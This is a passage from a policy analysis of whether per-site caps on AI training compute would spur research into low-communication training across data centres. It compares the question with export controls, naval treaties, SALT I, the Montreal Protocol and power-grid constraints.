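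Under a cap of 10,000, however, the company would need more than 900 sites, each able to send only about 1.6 petabits per second, and the design would fail. Epoch says that a network of more than a thousand sites would need different strategies. Fibre is therefore a good substitute for research only if the cap is fairly loose, and a poor one if it is very strict.

### A $1 billion run at eight sites

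As a smaller example, suppose a company wants a run that would cost $1 billion at one site, but the cap forces it to use eight sites. If each site holds 100,000 H100-equivalents, the company needs about 4,400 racks in total, which would cost about $13 billion at Epoch's price. Spread over four years, that cost comes to about $0.9 billion per 100 days, so $1 billion is a reasonable figure for a run of that length.

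With eight replicas, Epoch's reading of Google's experiments implies a penalty of 1.5, so the company would have to run its eight sites for 150 days instead of 100, at an extra cost of $500 million. Without fibre, a method that removed the penalty would be worth up to that much to the company on this run. With fibre already in place, synchronous training would take at most five extra days and cost an extra $50 million, so the same method would be worth only about $50 million.

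Raising the cap from 100,000 to 800,000 H100-equivalents would let the company train at one site. Without fibre, this would be worth an average of about $710 per extra H100-equivalent allowed, and with fibre about $70. These are rough shadow prices for a single run. An H100-equivalent of racks costs nearly $17,000, so in either case the cap costs the company little compared with what it pays for its chips.

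These figures are illustrative, and the weakest assumption is that the fibre is already there. Epoch's network is cheap relative to its cluster partly because the cluster is so large. A trench costs the same per kilometre whatever the size of the sites it connects, so the network makes up a larger share of the cost of a smaller run. The table uses Epoch's prices and link speed for eight sites. That speed is probably more than this run would need, so the network costs are on the high side.

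| How the company links its eight sites | Extra cost if one run pays for the network | Extra cost per run if five runs share it |
|---|---|---|
| Today's low-communication methods | $500 million | $500 million |
| Fibre already in place | $50 million | $50 million |
| New ring of 1,000 km | $150 million | $70 million |
| New ring of 4,800 km | $380 million | $120 million |

A company that had to build a long ring for a single run would save only about a quarter by choosing fibre, so it would value a better method at up to $380 million rather than $50 million. If it expected to use the ring for years, the value would be much closer to $50 million. Fibre therefore weakens the incentive most for companies with large, continuing training programmes, which are also the companies a site cap would be most likely to constrain.

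The penalty of 1.5 is also uncertain because it came from small models. Using the factor of 1.25 measured at 2.4 billion parameters would halve the $500 million. If the penalty disappears in very large models, today's methods are already good enough and a cap would create no incentive to improve them.

The example may also understate the reward. It puts no value on time, though a company that finished 50 days late could lose far more than the cost of the computing. Fibre would cut the delay to five days, and the loss from delay by the same factor of ten. A successful method could also be used for many runs. If three companies each planned five such runs, the total saving would be $7.5 billion without fibre and $750 million with it. Even the $50 million saved on a single run with fibre would pay for a substantial research team. Companies would therefore still have an incentive to do the research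 if they had fibre, but they would have to weigh it against the chance that the research fails.

### How strongly does research respond to higher costs?

Nobody has measured how research on AI training responds to the cost of training. The best evidence on how research responds to costs in general comes from energy. Popp (2003), in *Lessons From Patents*, summarises his earlier study of how American patenting in 11 energy technologies responded to energy prices. The study measured each technology's yearly share of all domestic patent applications, so that a general rise in patenting would not look like a response to prices. It also used citations between patents to estimate how useful existing knowledge was to inventors.

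In the long run, a 10% rise in energy prices raised patenting in these fields by about 3.5%. Popp's estimates imply that about 17% of that increase came in the year of the price rise and about 60% within five years. Ley, Stucki and Woerter found a response of nearly the same size in 18 rich countries over 30 years. Industries produced 3.4% more green inventions when average energy prices over the previous five years were 10% higher.

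If AI research responded in the same way, a 50% rise in the cost of a large run would increase research on linking sites by about 15% in the long run, and a 5% rise, as with fibre, by less than 2%. Neither would be a dramatic acceleration. Five years is also a long time in this field, since DiLoCo dates only from 2023.

These averages could be badly wrong for a young technology. American inventors applied for 10 solar energy patents in 1972, 36 in 1973, 104 in 1974 and 218 in 1975, after the first oil crisis. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp 1999), an early draft of the study, suggests that some of these inventions came "off the shelf", meaning that inventors already knew how to make them and brought them to market once prices made them worthwhile. Low-communication training may be in a similar position. The main methods are public, but they still need a large developer willing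 to test them at scale. A cap might quickly prompt those tests without producing many new ideas.

However, patenting in most of the energy technologies peaked in the late 1970s, even though prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, as each discovery made further improvements harder. Much of the easy progress on training over links between a few large sites may also have already happened.

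Carbon pricing in Europe is a closer comparison, because the rule depends on the size of individual plants. Since 2005, the EU's Emissions Trading System has required large power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. A company whose plants are all below the size limits is exempt, even if it is as large overall as a regulated company. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used this exemption to match regulated companies with similar unregulated ones and compared how their patenting changed after 2005.

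The system raised low-carbon patenting by 36.2% among the 3,428 regulated companies that the researchers could match, or by 9.1% across all 5,500 or so in the data. The researchers had expected much less. Permits averaged about €10 per tonne in the early years, enough to raise industrial energy prices by about 5%, and earlier work by Popp implied that this would increase patenting by under 2%. The researchers note that companies may respond more to the prices they expect than to those they are paying. Similarly, a company that expected governments to tighten a site cap later might invest in low-communication training well before the cap cost it much.

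Yet the system raised low-carbon patenting across Europe by less than 1%, because the regulated companies held only a small share of all patents. It accounted for only 2% of the surge after 2005. The researchers also looked at 12,000 companies likely to supply or buy the technology and found no compelling evidence that they had responded. A cap on AI sites might have a larger overall effect, because the few companies it would bind have most of the money and chips for large experiments. But most of the low-carbon surge would have happened without the permits, and low-communication training may likewise progress for reasons unrelated to a cap.

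The record of earlier pollution permits strengthens the case for fibre. When the United States introduced tradable permits for sulphur dioxide in 1995, power companies installed existing exhaust scrubbers and bought coal with less sulphur, and patenting in the field fell. Calel reports that companies also mostly adopted available technology under American limits on nitrogen oxides and lead in petrol. His own study of about 900 British companies found the opposite for European carbon permits. Regulated companies raised their low-carbon patenting and research spending by roughly 20–30%, but showed no sign of adopting existing low-carbon technology on a large scale. Calel calls these estimates "more suggestive than definitive", because some of them shrink toward zero when he changes the method.

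His explanation is that earlier regulation had already produced mature ways to remove sulphur, while carbon dioxide was a newer concern. By this reasoning, a site cap should lead companies to adopt synchronous training over fibre wherever that technology is mature. Google's and Nvidia's experience suggests that it is mature for a few sites and moderate distances. A company that had to link hundreds of small sites would be closer to the European carbon case and would have more reason to do research.

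The wording of a rule can also steer research. Before 1990, American law required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur. Popp found that inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur, because the law did not reward removing more than 90%. After Congress switched to tradable permits, there were fewer scrubber patents, but the new inventions removed more sulphur. A site cap would similarly reward the cheapest ways to comply, but not limiting the total size of a training run.

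### Would the results spread?

A fibre ring helps only the company that owns or leases it, while a published training method helps anyone with chips at more than one site, including companies in countries that have no cap. A cap that led companies to publish more research could therefore do lasting harm to other attempts to control training, whereas laying cable would mostly weaken the cap itself.

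Knowledge tends to spread. Popp estimates that the median energy patent saved the industries that used it $14.5 million in the long run, while those industries spent about $2.25 million on research per patent. Much of the gain usually goes to companies other than the inventor. The spread of results would make each discovery more damaging to a site cap, but it would also give companies less reason to pay for the research, since they might prefer to wait for a rival to do it.

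Companies can avoid this by keeping their methods secret. Google published DiLoCo and its successors, but a company that could train a much larger model than its capped rivals would have good reason to keep its method secret. A cap might therefore increase research but reduce publication. How far the results spread would then depend on leaks, on researchers changing jobs and on rivals working out the method for themselves. There is no good evidence on how these effects would balance out.

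Hicks distinguished inventions that are worth using only after the price change that prompted them from those that would have been worth using at the old prices, if anyone had known of them. A method for linking hundreds of tiny sites would probably be of the first kind, since a company free to build one large site would have little use for it. A method that let large replicas work together with no loss of quality would be of the second kind. Once published, it would appeal to uncapped companies too, because it would help them cope with broken chips and use computing power they already have in several places, and companies would keep using it after a government repealed the cap.

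The method would mainly benefit governments and companies that already have several large data centres but no fast links between them. It would probably help volunteers on the ordinary internet much less. Epoch thinks low-communication training over such connections is unlikely to produce any frontier model.

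## Have earlier limits on size or links redirected research?

No government has imposed a per-site cap on AI computing, so the closest evidence comes from limits on other things. Four resemble a site cap in some way: an American export rule that slowed the links between AI chips sold to China, the naval treaties that limited the size of warships in the 1920s and 1930s, the 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet missile launchers, and the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Engineers adapted to all four. It is harder to say how much new research the limits caused, because the technology people associate with each one already existed in some form when the limit took effect.

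### The 2022 rule on links between chips

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began to require a licence for sending advanced AI chips to China, and it would normally refuse one. It wanted to limit China's access to advanced computing for military purposes. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), the rule covered chips that exceeded a threshold for computing speed and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions. A very fast chip with slow enough links therefore remained legal to export.

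Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the differences from the perspective of a customer, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Nvidia cut the speed of NVLink, the connection between chips in the same server, from 900 to 400 GB/s. It also reduced the chip's speed on 64-bit numbers, which matter for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI. These changes took no new research because Nvidia only had to slow down an existing product.

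The rule did not restrict the network between servers. DeepSeek gave each server of eight H800s eight connections of 400 gigabits per second over InfiniBand, a type of network common in large data centres, partly to make up for the slower NVLink. Leasing more fibre between sites would be a similar response to a site cap.

### How DeepSeek trained on the slower chips

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that training took 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. V3 scored about as well as the leading American models of the time on several benchmarks, so many people concluded that the export rule had forced DeepSeek to invent a cheaper way of training.

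V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, called experts, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. This cuts the arithmetic to about 250 billion operations per token, compared with about 2,450 billion for Meta's LLaMA 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters. But a mixture of experts needs more communication. DeepSeek spread each group of experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so every token had to travel to the chips that held its experts and the results had to come back. These exchanges took about as long as the computing. Most of DeepSeek's work on bandwidth went into coping with the communication needs of a design it had chosen.

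DeepSeek's first remedy was to overlap computation with data exchange. Its DualPipe algorithm runs batches of text through the model in both directions at once, so that the chips can compute for one batch while they exchange data for another. If each task takes one second, a perfect overlap cuts the total from two seconds to one. DeepSeek reports that nearly all of the data exchange overlapped with computation. Streaming DiLoCo also overlaps the two, but between data centres, and Google developed it with no limit on the chips it could use.

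DeepSeek's second remedy was to make the model choose each token's experts from at most four servers. Each token in V3 uses eight experts, which could otherwise sit in eight different servers, so the network might have to carry eight copies of it. The limit halves the worst-case traffic between servers to four copies, and NVLink passes each copy on to the right chips inside the server.

DeepSeek also did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This halved the size of the tokens sent to the experts, but DeepSeek kept the returning results in 16 bits, so total traffic fell by about a quarter. The larger gains were in memory use and in the theoretical speed of the arithmetic, which doubled. In tests on two smaller models, rounding to 8 bits raised the loss by less than 0.25%.

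Finally, DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training. This common technique splits the arithmetic of each layer among several chips, which must swap partial results many times in every step. It works well over fast NVLink connections but badly over slow ones.

The table summarises these choices and the network layout. The last column is a judgement about what DeepSeek would have done with ordinary H100s.

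| Choice | Main effect | Reason DeepSeek gave | Likely without the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | A tenth of the arithmetic of LLaMA 3.1, but more traffic | Lower training cost | Yes |
| Overlapping computing and exchange | Hides nearly all the traffic | Heavy traffic between servers, and less idle time in general | Probably |
| At most four servers per token | Halves worst-case traffic between servers | NVLink is faster than InfiniBand | Probably |
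| 8-bit arithmetic | Faster computing, less memory, about a quarter less traffic | Lower training cost | Yes |
| Two-layer network in eight separate planes | About 40% cheaper per chip than a three-layer network | Lower cost, and faults stay in one plane | Yes |
| No tensor parallelism in training | Avoids the heaviest use of NVLink | Inefficient on the H800's slow links | Less likely |

### How much of this did the rule cause?

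Avoiding tensor parallelism is the choice most clearly connected with the rule, because Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the H800's limited NVLink speed. They also present DualPipe and the four-server limit as ways to work within the H800's constraints, but the connection with the rule is weaker there because both mainly deal with traffic between servers, which the rule left alone. On an H100, NVLink would be more than twice as fast and InfiniBand no faster, so passing tokens along inside a server would have been even more attractive. DeepSeek also reports that DualPipe is more efficient than older methods when communication is light.

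DeepSeek made most of the other choices to save money. It describes itself as a small company competing with firms that own tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and it would have wanted cheap training under any export rule. Google had published a large mixture-of-experts system, GShard, before the October 2022 rule. Nvidia's chips already supported training in 8-bit numbers, though DeepSeek says nobody had released a large open model trained that way. DeepSeek carried its mixture of experts over from its previous model, V2, but V2 also came out after the rule, so there is no model from before the rule to compare with V3.

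The limit on the number of chips may have mattered more than the limit on links. DeepSeek's network could have connected 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues report that the company installed just over 2,000 "due to policy and regulatory constraints", which they do not name. With so few chips, any saving in arithmetic was valuable, which may explain why DeepSeek put so much effort into mixture of experts and 8-bit numbers.

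One part of the 2022 rule came close to being a cap on sites. It required a licence for chips going to any "supercomputer" in China. According to the accounting firm KPMG, this meant a system that can do 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (a cube with sides of about 10.6 metres). An H100 does about 67 trillion FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers, so roughly 3,000 of them would reach the 32-bit threshold. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips had about two-thirds of that speed, though it is not clear whether the definition influenced the size of the cluster. A company could have avoided the definition by spreading its machines over a larger hall and connecting them with ordinary cables, without a new training method.

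### A short-lived limit

The limit on link speed lasted only a year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced it with thresholds for a chip's total computing speed and for that speed relative to the chip's area. The new thresholds covered the H800, so Nvidia could no longer sell it to China freely, although Chinese companies kept the ones they had. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes this revision and another in December 2024 as fixing loopholes.

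Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had the opposite weakness. Its NVLink ran at the full 900 GB/s, but it had only about 15% of the H100's computing speed on 16-bit numbers. Companies that bought H20s had little reason to save bandwidth inside a server but a strong reason to reduce computation. DeepSeek published DualPipe 14 months after the American government had abandoned the limit that supposedly prompted it. Similarly, if governments replaced a site cap with a limit on total compute after a year or two, the research prompted by the cap might appear only afterwards, and would still be available to everyone.

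### Studies of the export controls

Researchers disagree about how much the controls changed Chinese research. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) presents DeepSeek's work on the H800 as an adjustment to the controls and as evidence that China can innovate under constraint. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that Tencent used software and modelling techniques to get more out of the weaker H20 chips it used for its Hunyuan-Large model. However, they regard this as an example of efficiency gains across machine learning as a whole. If those gains were general, Chinese companies would have benefited from many of them without any controls.

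*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had held back innovation. The affected companies spent more on research and filed more patents. This fits the theory of induced innovation, but the companies made chips and did not train models. The sample is also small, and the American government may have targeted companies that were already growing quickly. No published study seems to compare Chinese AI developers with similar developers who could buy faster chips, so the effect of the controls on training methods remains open to interpretation.

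Chinese companies also had other ways to respond to the controls, which made research less necessary. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* lists stockpiling chips and renting computing power through the cloud, and Gupta and colleagues describe widespread evasion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* suggests that Chinese owners of large clusters may have released less information to avoid American attention, especially if they were using smuggled chips. Similarly, a company that broke a site cap by hiding a large site would not need low-communication training.

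The H800 episode resembles a site cap because a legal limit made one kind of link the bottleneck. DeepSeek responded by using that link less and keeping the chips busy while data moved, as low-communication methods also do. But all of its chips were in one cluster, with links that were fast by ordinary standards, and they trained synchronously. V3's training doesn't show that a cap on sites would lead companies to merge separate replicas, or that they would solve the problem of replicas drifting apart. The episode suggests that a company with a limited cluster first tries to get more out of it.

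### Warships built to a limit

The naval treaties between the world wars are the closest match to a site cap in form. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922, after an expensive race to build battleships. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*, it limited each cruiser, a fast warship smaller than a battleship, to 10,000 tons, but did not limit the number of cruisers each country could build. For battleships, it also capped each country's total tonnage, which the U.S. Navy gives as 500,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 300,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

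Navies soon built cruisers up to the limit. Britain's largest cruisers were already close to 10,000 tons, but most were much smaller. By December 1924, a press report headed *Naval Construction* listed plans for eight powerful new cruisers in the United States, six each in Japan and France, and two in Italy. The StMU Research Scholars, who are students at an American university, sum up the result as "The ceiling had become the floor." The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) credited the Washington conference with creating the 10,000-ton, 8-inch-gun type of cruiser. A site cap could similarly lead companies that would have built smaller sites to treat the legal maximum as the standard size, particularly if they expected rivals to build to it.

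The limit also gave American builders a reason to save weight, and they could earn bonuses for doing so. They used aluminium and other light metals, and much more welding than before, because welded plates need no rivets or overlapping edges. Designers were so worried about exceeding the limit that the first eight ships came out about 1,000 tons under it, wasting tonnage that could have gone into armour. Welding was already in use before the treaty, and the British shipbuilder Cammell Laird had launched an all-welded cargo ship, the *Fullagar*, in 1920. The treaty seems to have brought welding into large warships sooner, though shipbuilders also had commercial reasons to adopt it.

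The best evidence that the treaty affected design comes from choices that designers would have had little reason to make without it. The treaty's "standard displacement" did not count fuel, and designers thought it might not count drinking water either. According to *Treaty Cruiser*, American designers put the drinking water in the overhanging backs of the gun turrets, where its weight balanced the guns. Any other counterweight would have used up part of the 10,000 tons allowed.

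A site cap would create similar opportunities. MIRI's draft treaty counts H100-equivalents by speed on 16-bit numbers. If a cap used that measure, chipmakers could sell chips that were ordinary at 16-bit arithmetic but much faster at 8-bit or 4-bit. A site full of them would stay within the cap and do far more training than the legislators intended. Chipmakers already have reasons to improve low-precision arithmetic, but the cap would give them another.

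Some navies cheated. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at 10,000 tons, though they displaced more than 11,000, and Japan understated the size of its Mogami class by even more. Others moved resources into types of ship that the treaty restricted less. The limits on battleships encouraged countries to convert unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them, which the U.S. Navy calls a perhaps unintended consequence. The treaty also limited carriers, but it allowed the large ones that came from these conversions.

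Even so, the treaty's effect on cruisers does not suggest that a site cap would speed up low-communication training. Navies could already use signals and radio to make ten cruisers fight as one fleet, so engineers didn't need to invent a way to make small ships work together. They worked instead on getting more speed and firepower from each ton, much as AI researchers might work on getting more training from each chip. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then capped the total cruiser tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan, which made the limit on each ship much less important. Governments could likewise cap total compute if they found a site cap too easy to avoid.

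### Missile launchers and the warheads on them

The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in May 1972. It limited the number of missile launchers each country could have, but not the number of nuclear warheads on each missile. Both countries came to rely on multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to send warheads to several targets. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, gives the ceilings as 1,054 American and 1,607 Soviet launchers for land-based missiles, and 656 and 740 for submarine missiles. In June 1972 an American official put the totals at about 5,900 American warheads and 3,700 Soviet ones, so the United States had more warheads despite having fewer launchers, with about 3.5 warheads for every launcher it was allowed.

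This appears to be a clear case of a limit redirecting research. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who led the American arms control agency, warned that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told senators in 1972 that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where he believed the United States had the advantage.

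The US authorised and tested MIRVs before negotiations on SALT I began in late 1969, so the dates do not support the idea that SALT I caused the invention. According to a declassified history summarised in the National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, 1962 was the key year for the concept. By then American laboratories had designed small enough warheads, and engineers were working on rocket stages that could put several satellites into different orbits. President Johnson authorised the programme in January 1965. The first test took place in August 1968, and the US deployed its first land-based missile with MIRVs in 1970.

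Historians also disagree about why the United States developed MIRVs. Kieninger writes that Soviet missile defences around Moscow triggered the programme. But he also writes that the Soviet Union began building those defences in 1966, more than a year after Johnson's decision. *The Origin of MIRV* cites testimony from Pentagon officials that the first purpose was to hit more targets. In 1961 and 1962, planners had found that they had more targets than missiles.

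One earlier limit did encourage the development of MIRVs. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary for most of the 1960s, wanted to stop the military from buying many more missiles. He supported MIRVs partly because they would let him hold the number of launchers steady while covering more targets. His ceiling was one government's decision about its own spending, made years before any treaty. It suggests that limiting launchers makes it more attractive to put more warheads on each one, though McNamara also had other reasons to want MIRVs.

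By 1972 the limit did not bind the United States, so its shadow price was zero. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* points out that the American totals in SALT I were exactly the ones the Pentagon had chosen long before the talks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had approved the American negotiating position only after the first MIRV test. Having MIRV technology probably made the limit easier to accept. An AI company that could already train across many sites might support a site cap for the same reason, and its support would suggest that the cap would have little effect.

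The case for some effect is stronger for timing and for the Soviet Union. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* concludes that both countries would probably have adopted MIRVs eventually, but that the talks sped up adoption because they focused on launchers. The physicist Herbert York, who had directed Pentagon research, argued however that so many separate projects were leading to MIRVs that the United States would still have had them by the early 1970s even if many of those projects had been cancelled.

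The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in about 1974, after SALT I, and Kieninger reports that it then added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office notes that the Soviet Union had several new missiles in development that SALT I allowed, and that it later fitted them with MIRVs. With launchers capped, putting more warheads on each missile was an obvious way to expand. But the Soviet Union was also trying to match the United States, which it would have had reason to do without a cap. The evidence doesn't show how much each motive contributed.

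SALT I also differs from a site cap because it limited the total number of launchers. The way around it was to put more into each launcher, whereas the way around a site cap is to build more sites. In both cases, a rule that counts only one part of a system makes technology that improves another part more useful. SALT I made an existing technology more useful, but there is little sign that it produced a new one.

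### Substitutes for CFCs

The Montreal Protocol provides much better evidence of cause and effect. In 1987 high-income countries agreed to reduce their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, foams and sprays and destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The first targets required a 50% cut by 1998. Amendments in 1990 and 1992 turned this into a complete ban. The agreement also restricted trade with countries that did not join, so companies could expect governments to enforce it.

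Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, measured how the protocol affected research. She took the 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned them each year. To separate the protocol's effect from general growth in research, she compared these counts with those for other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone.

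Before 1987 there were few patents or articles on the substitutes, and the numbers were not rising. Afterwards, patents rose by about 400% and articles by about 500% relative to the comparison group. Dugoua also used a stricter method, which compares the substitutes with a weighted mix of chemicals that matches them as closely as possible before 1987, and found smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. These lower figures are a safer guide, and even by them research more than doubled. The increase became statistically significant two to three years after countries signed the agreement. Dugoua published the study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in 2025.

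Other writers argue that the substitutes were already available and that the agreement succeeded because it was cheap. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, reports that DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, identified the leading substitute, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. The company applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives just before and after the agreement, and in 1988 one of its executives described a market of a billion pounds by weight.

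Dugoua accepts that chemists had known about the molecules for decades, but says companies still had to find out how toxic the substitutes were, how they behaved at different temperatures and whether existing equipment could use them. She also argues that if companies had kept finished inventions secret until the agreement made them valuable, patents should have jumped immediately after 1987, but they rose gradually over several years. Consumer pressure could also have caused the rise, since scientists had reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in 1985, but patents rose by about as much for substitutes that consumers never encountered as for substitutes overall.

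If low-communication training is in the position that HFC-134a was in before 1987, a cap would mainly lead to testing and adapting known methods. That research could still matter a great deal, because a company about to spend billions of dollars on a model has little use for untested methods.

An earlier rule on CFCs shows that a limit may not lead to research when existing products can meet the need. In 1977 the US Congress banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays from the following year. Companies switched to cheap alternatives such as pump sprays, and Dugoua finds no sign that the ban stimulated patents or articles on the 14 molecules. A full phase-out in refrigeration and air conditioning, by contrast, needed new chemicals. Under per-site compute caps, fibre between a few large sites is like the pump spray, because it already exists and meets the need.

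The response also depends on the size of the cost. A 1983 estimate suggested that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500% to 1,000%. Compared with that price rise, Dugoua's 135% increase in patents means that a 10% rise in price goes with 1.4% to 2.7% more patents, somewhat below Popp's long-run estimate for energy. At the same rate, the 50% extra cost of the eight-site run without fibre would raise research by 7% to 14%, and the 5% extra cost with fibre would raise it by about 1%. The Montreal Protocol had a large effect because it imposed a very large cost and companies expected it to become stricter.

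The protocol is nevertheless the least of the four like a site cap. It limited each country's total use of a substance, and research on substitutes served the rule's purpose. Dugoua argues that the new technology lowered the expected cost of further cuts, which made it easier for governments to agree on a complete ban. Research on linking sites would instead weaken a site cap, and governments would have to lower or replace the cap to get the same result.

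### What the cases have in common

In each case, the main technology existed before the limit, as DiLoCo would before any future cap. Judging by these cases, a cap would more likely speed up the development and use of known methods than produce a new kind of method.

The quickest responses required little research. Nvidia slowed an existing chip, navies rearranged weight, and companies replaced aerosols with pumps. Research grew most where those responses were not enough, as with CFCs in refrigeration.

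These cases probably exaggerate the effect of limits on research, however, because they are famous for what engineers did next. Few people would discuss the H800 if DeepSeek had not trained a strong model on it, and Chinese companies that bought the same chips and produced nothing remarkable are rarely mentioned. Limits that led companies to pay more, build less or install old equipment, such as the American aerosol ban and the sulphur dioxide permits, attract much less attention. Patenting fell after the sulphur dioxide permits were introduced.

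Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would list past limits without regard to what followed and count how many increased research. Dugoua's comparison group guards against crediting the Montreal Protocol with growth that would have happened anyway. But it does not make the protocol a typical agreement, and she calls it one of the rare successes of global environmental cooperation. Her estimate is therefore better evidence of what a strict and credible limit can do than of what limits usually do.

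## Do power shortages already give firms the same reasons?

Research on CFC substitutes was flat until governments limited CFCs, but research on training across sites is already growing without a cap. If power shortages explain that growth, the research would happen at about the same time with or without a cap.

Power shortages are a convincing explanation for fast fibre between a few very large sites, but a much weaker one for methods that cope with slow links or with many small sites. A company short of power would rarely need these methods, and the people developing them mostly have other motives.

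### Why one big site struggles to get power

American utilities can often supply a few hundred megawatts in one place but struggle to supply several gigawatts. John Ketchum, chief executive of the utility NextEra, has said that some sites could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. Epoch AI reports both remarks and says that requests to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, so a company that applied at the end of 2026 would wait until at least the middle of 2031.

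Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for a single huge customer, because demand for AI could fall or the customer could go bankrupt. They can more easily find new customers for several smaller connections. The strongest American transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A large cluster can also make the grid unstable, because its demand can swing by hundreds of megawatts.

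Smaller sites can use capacity that already exists. Utilities build for the few hours of highest demand, so many power plants stand idle for most of the year. The Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland has nearly 800 MW to spare, the most that Epoch found at any single plant, and generates only 2% of what it could in a year. Epoch cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the existing grid could supply 76 GW of new data centres if those centres cut their consumption for about 22 hours a year. That spare capacity is spread across many places, so a company that wanted 10 GW of it would have to build many sites.

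### The pauses in Texas and New York

In 2026 two American states made it even harder to connect a large site to the grid. On 3 August Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres seeking a grid connection, and told regulators not to connect any more until it was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) reported that large users had requested 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centres.

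According to the National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, ERCOT, which runs the Texas grid, then halted its first group study of large requests and stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. Regulators were issuing those permits again by 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections. The pause may continue after Abbott leaves office, as he lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa. She promised an immediate moratorium on data centres, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

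The 474 GW figure overstates the shortage, because many of the requests will never become data centres. When ERCOT sorted the requests in September, it excluded projects totalling 302 GW from the study and put only 66 GW in its top tier. Even 66 GW is nearly three-quarters of Texas's record demand.

New York acted earlier, but its decision matters less. In July Governor Kathy Hochul suspended state environmental permits for one year for data centres that would use more than 50 MW (WXXI News, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). The largest data centres had not been going to New York anyway, according to The News Minute's *New York imposes a one year data center moratorium as concerns grow*. Politicians have proposed moratoriums in at least a dozen states with little success, and Maine's governor vetoed one.

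These orders resemble site caps because they depend on how much power a single site would use. The table converts the power into computing capacity, assuming the same Nvidia racks as Epoch's 10-gigawatt design.

| Limit or obstacle | Power at one site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| New York's pause on permits | above 50 MW | above 46,000 |
| ERCOT's pause on switching on new sites | 75 MW or more | 69,000 or more |
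| The example site cap | about 110 MW | 100,000 |
| Grid requests that take over 55 months | above 200 MW | above 180,000 |
| Spare capacity at one gas plant in Epoch's design | 300 to 800 MW | 275,000 to 730,000 |

A permanent national rule at either state's threshold would make a cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents redundant. But the two pauses are local and temporary, and companies can avoid them without any new training method by building in another state. In Texas, they may also be able to build in one of the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or generate all their own power and stay off the grid, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026).

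Large projects also recover quickly. Within days of the environmental permits resuming, Politico reported that Texas had issued one to SpaceX for a $24 billion data centre. Epoch estimates that a large AI site typically costs close to $30 billion per gigawatt, so SpaceX's site would be about 0.8 GW.

### Companies that already link their sites

Microsoft gives the clearest evidence that power shortages push companies to split training across sites. Its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta began operating in October 2025, and a dedicated fibre network connects it to another Fairwater site in Wisconsin. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the availability of land and power made it attractive, and "at this point necessary", to spread the work over distant places. The company's *Infinite scale* (2025) adds that large training jobs are quickly outgrowing the power and space of a single facility.

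Microsoft responded by paying for better links and kept its usual way of training. It deployed 120,000 miles of fibre for the network, which increased its total mileage by more than 25% in a year. Some of the cable was new, and some it had acquired years earlier for other purposes. The training is synchronous, so Microsoft tries to make its routes as direct as possible.

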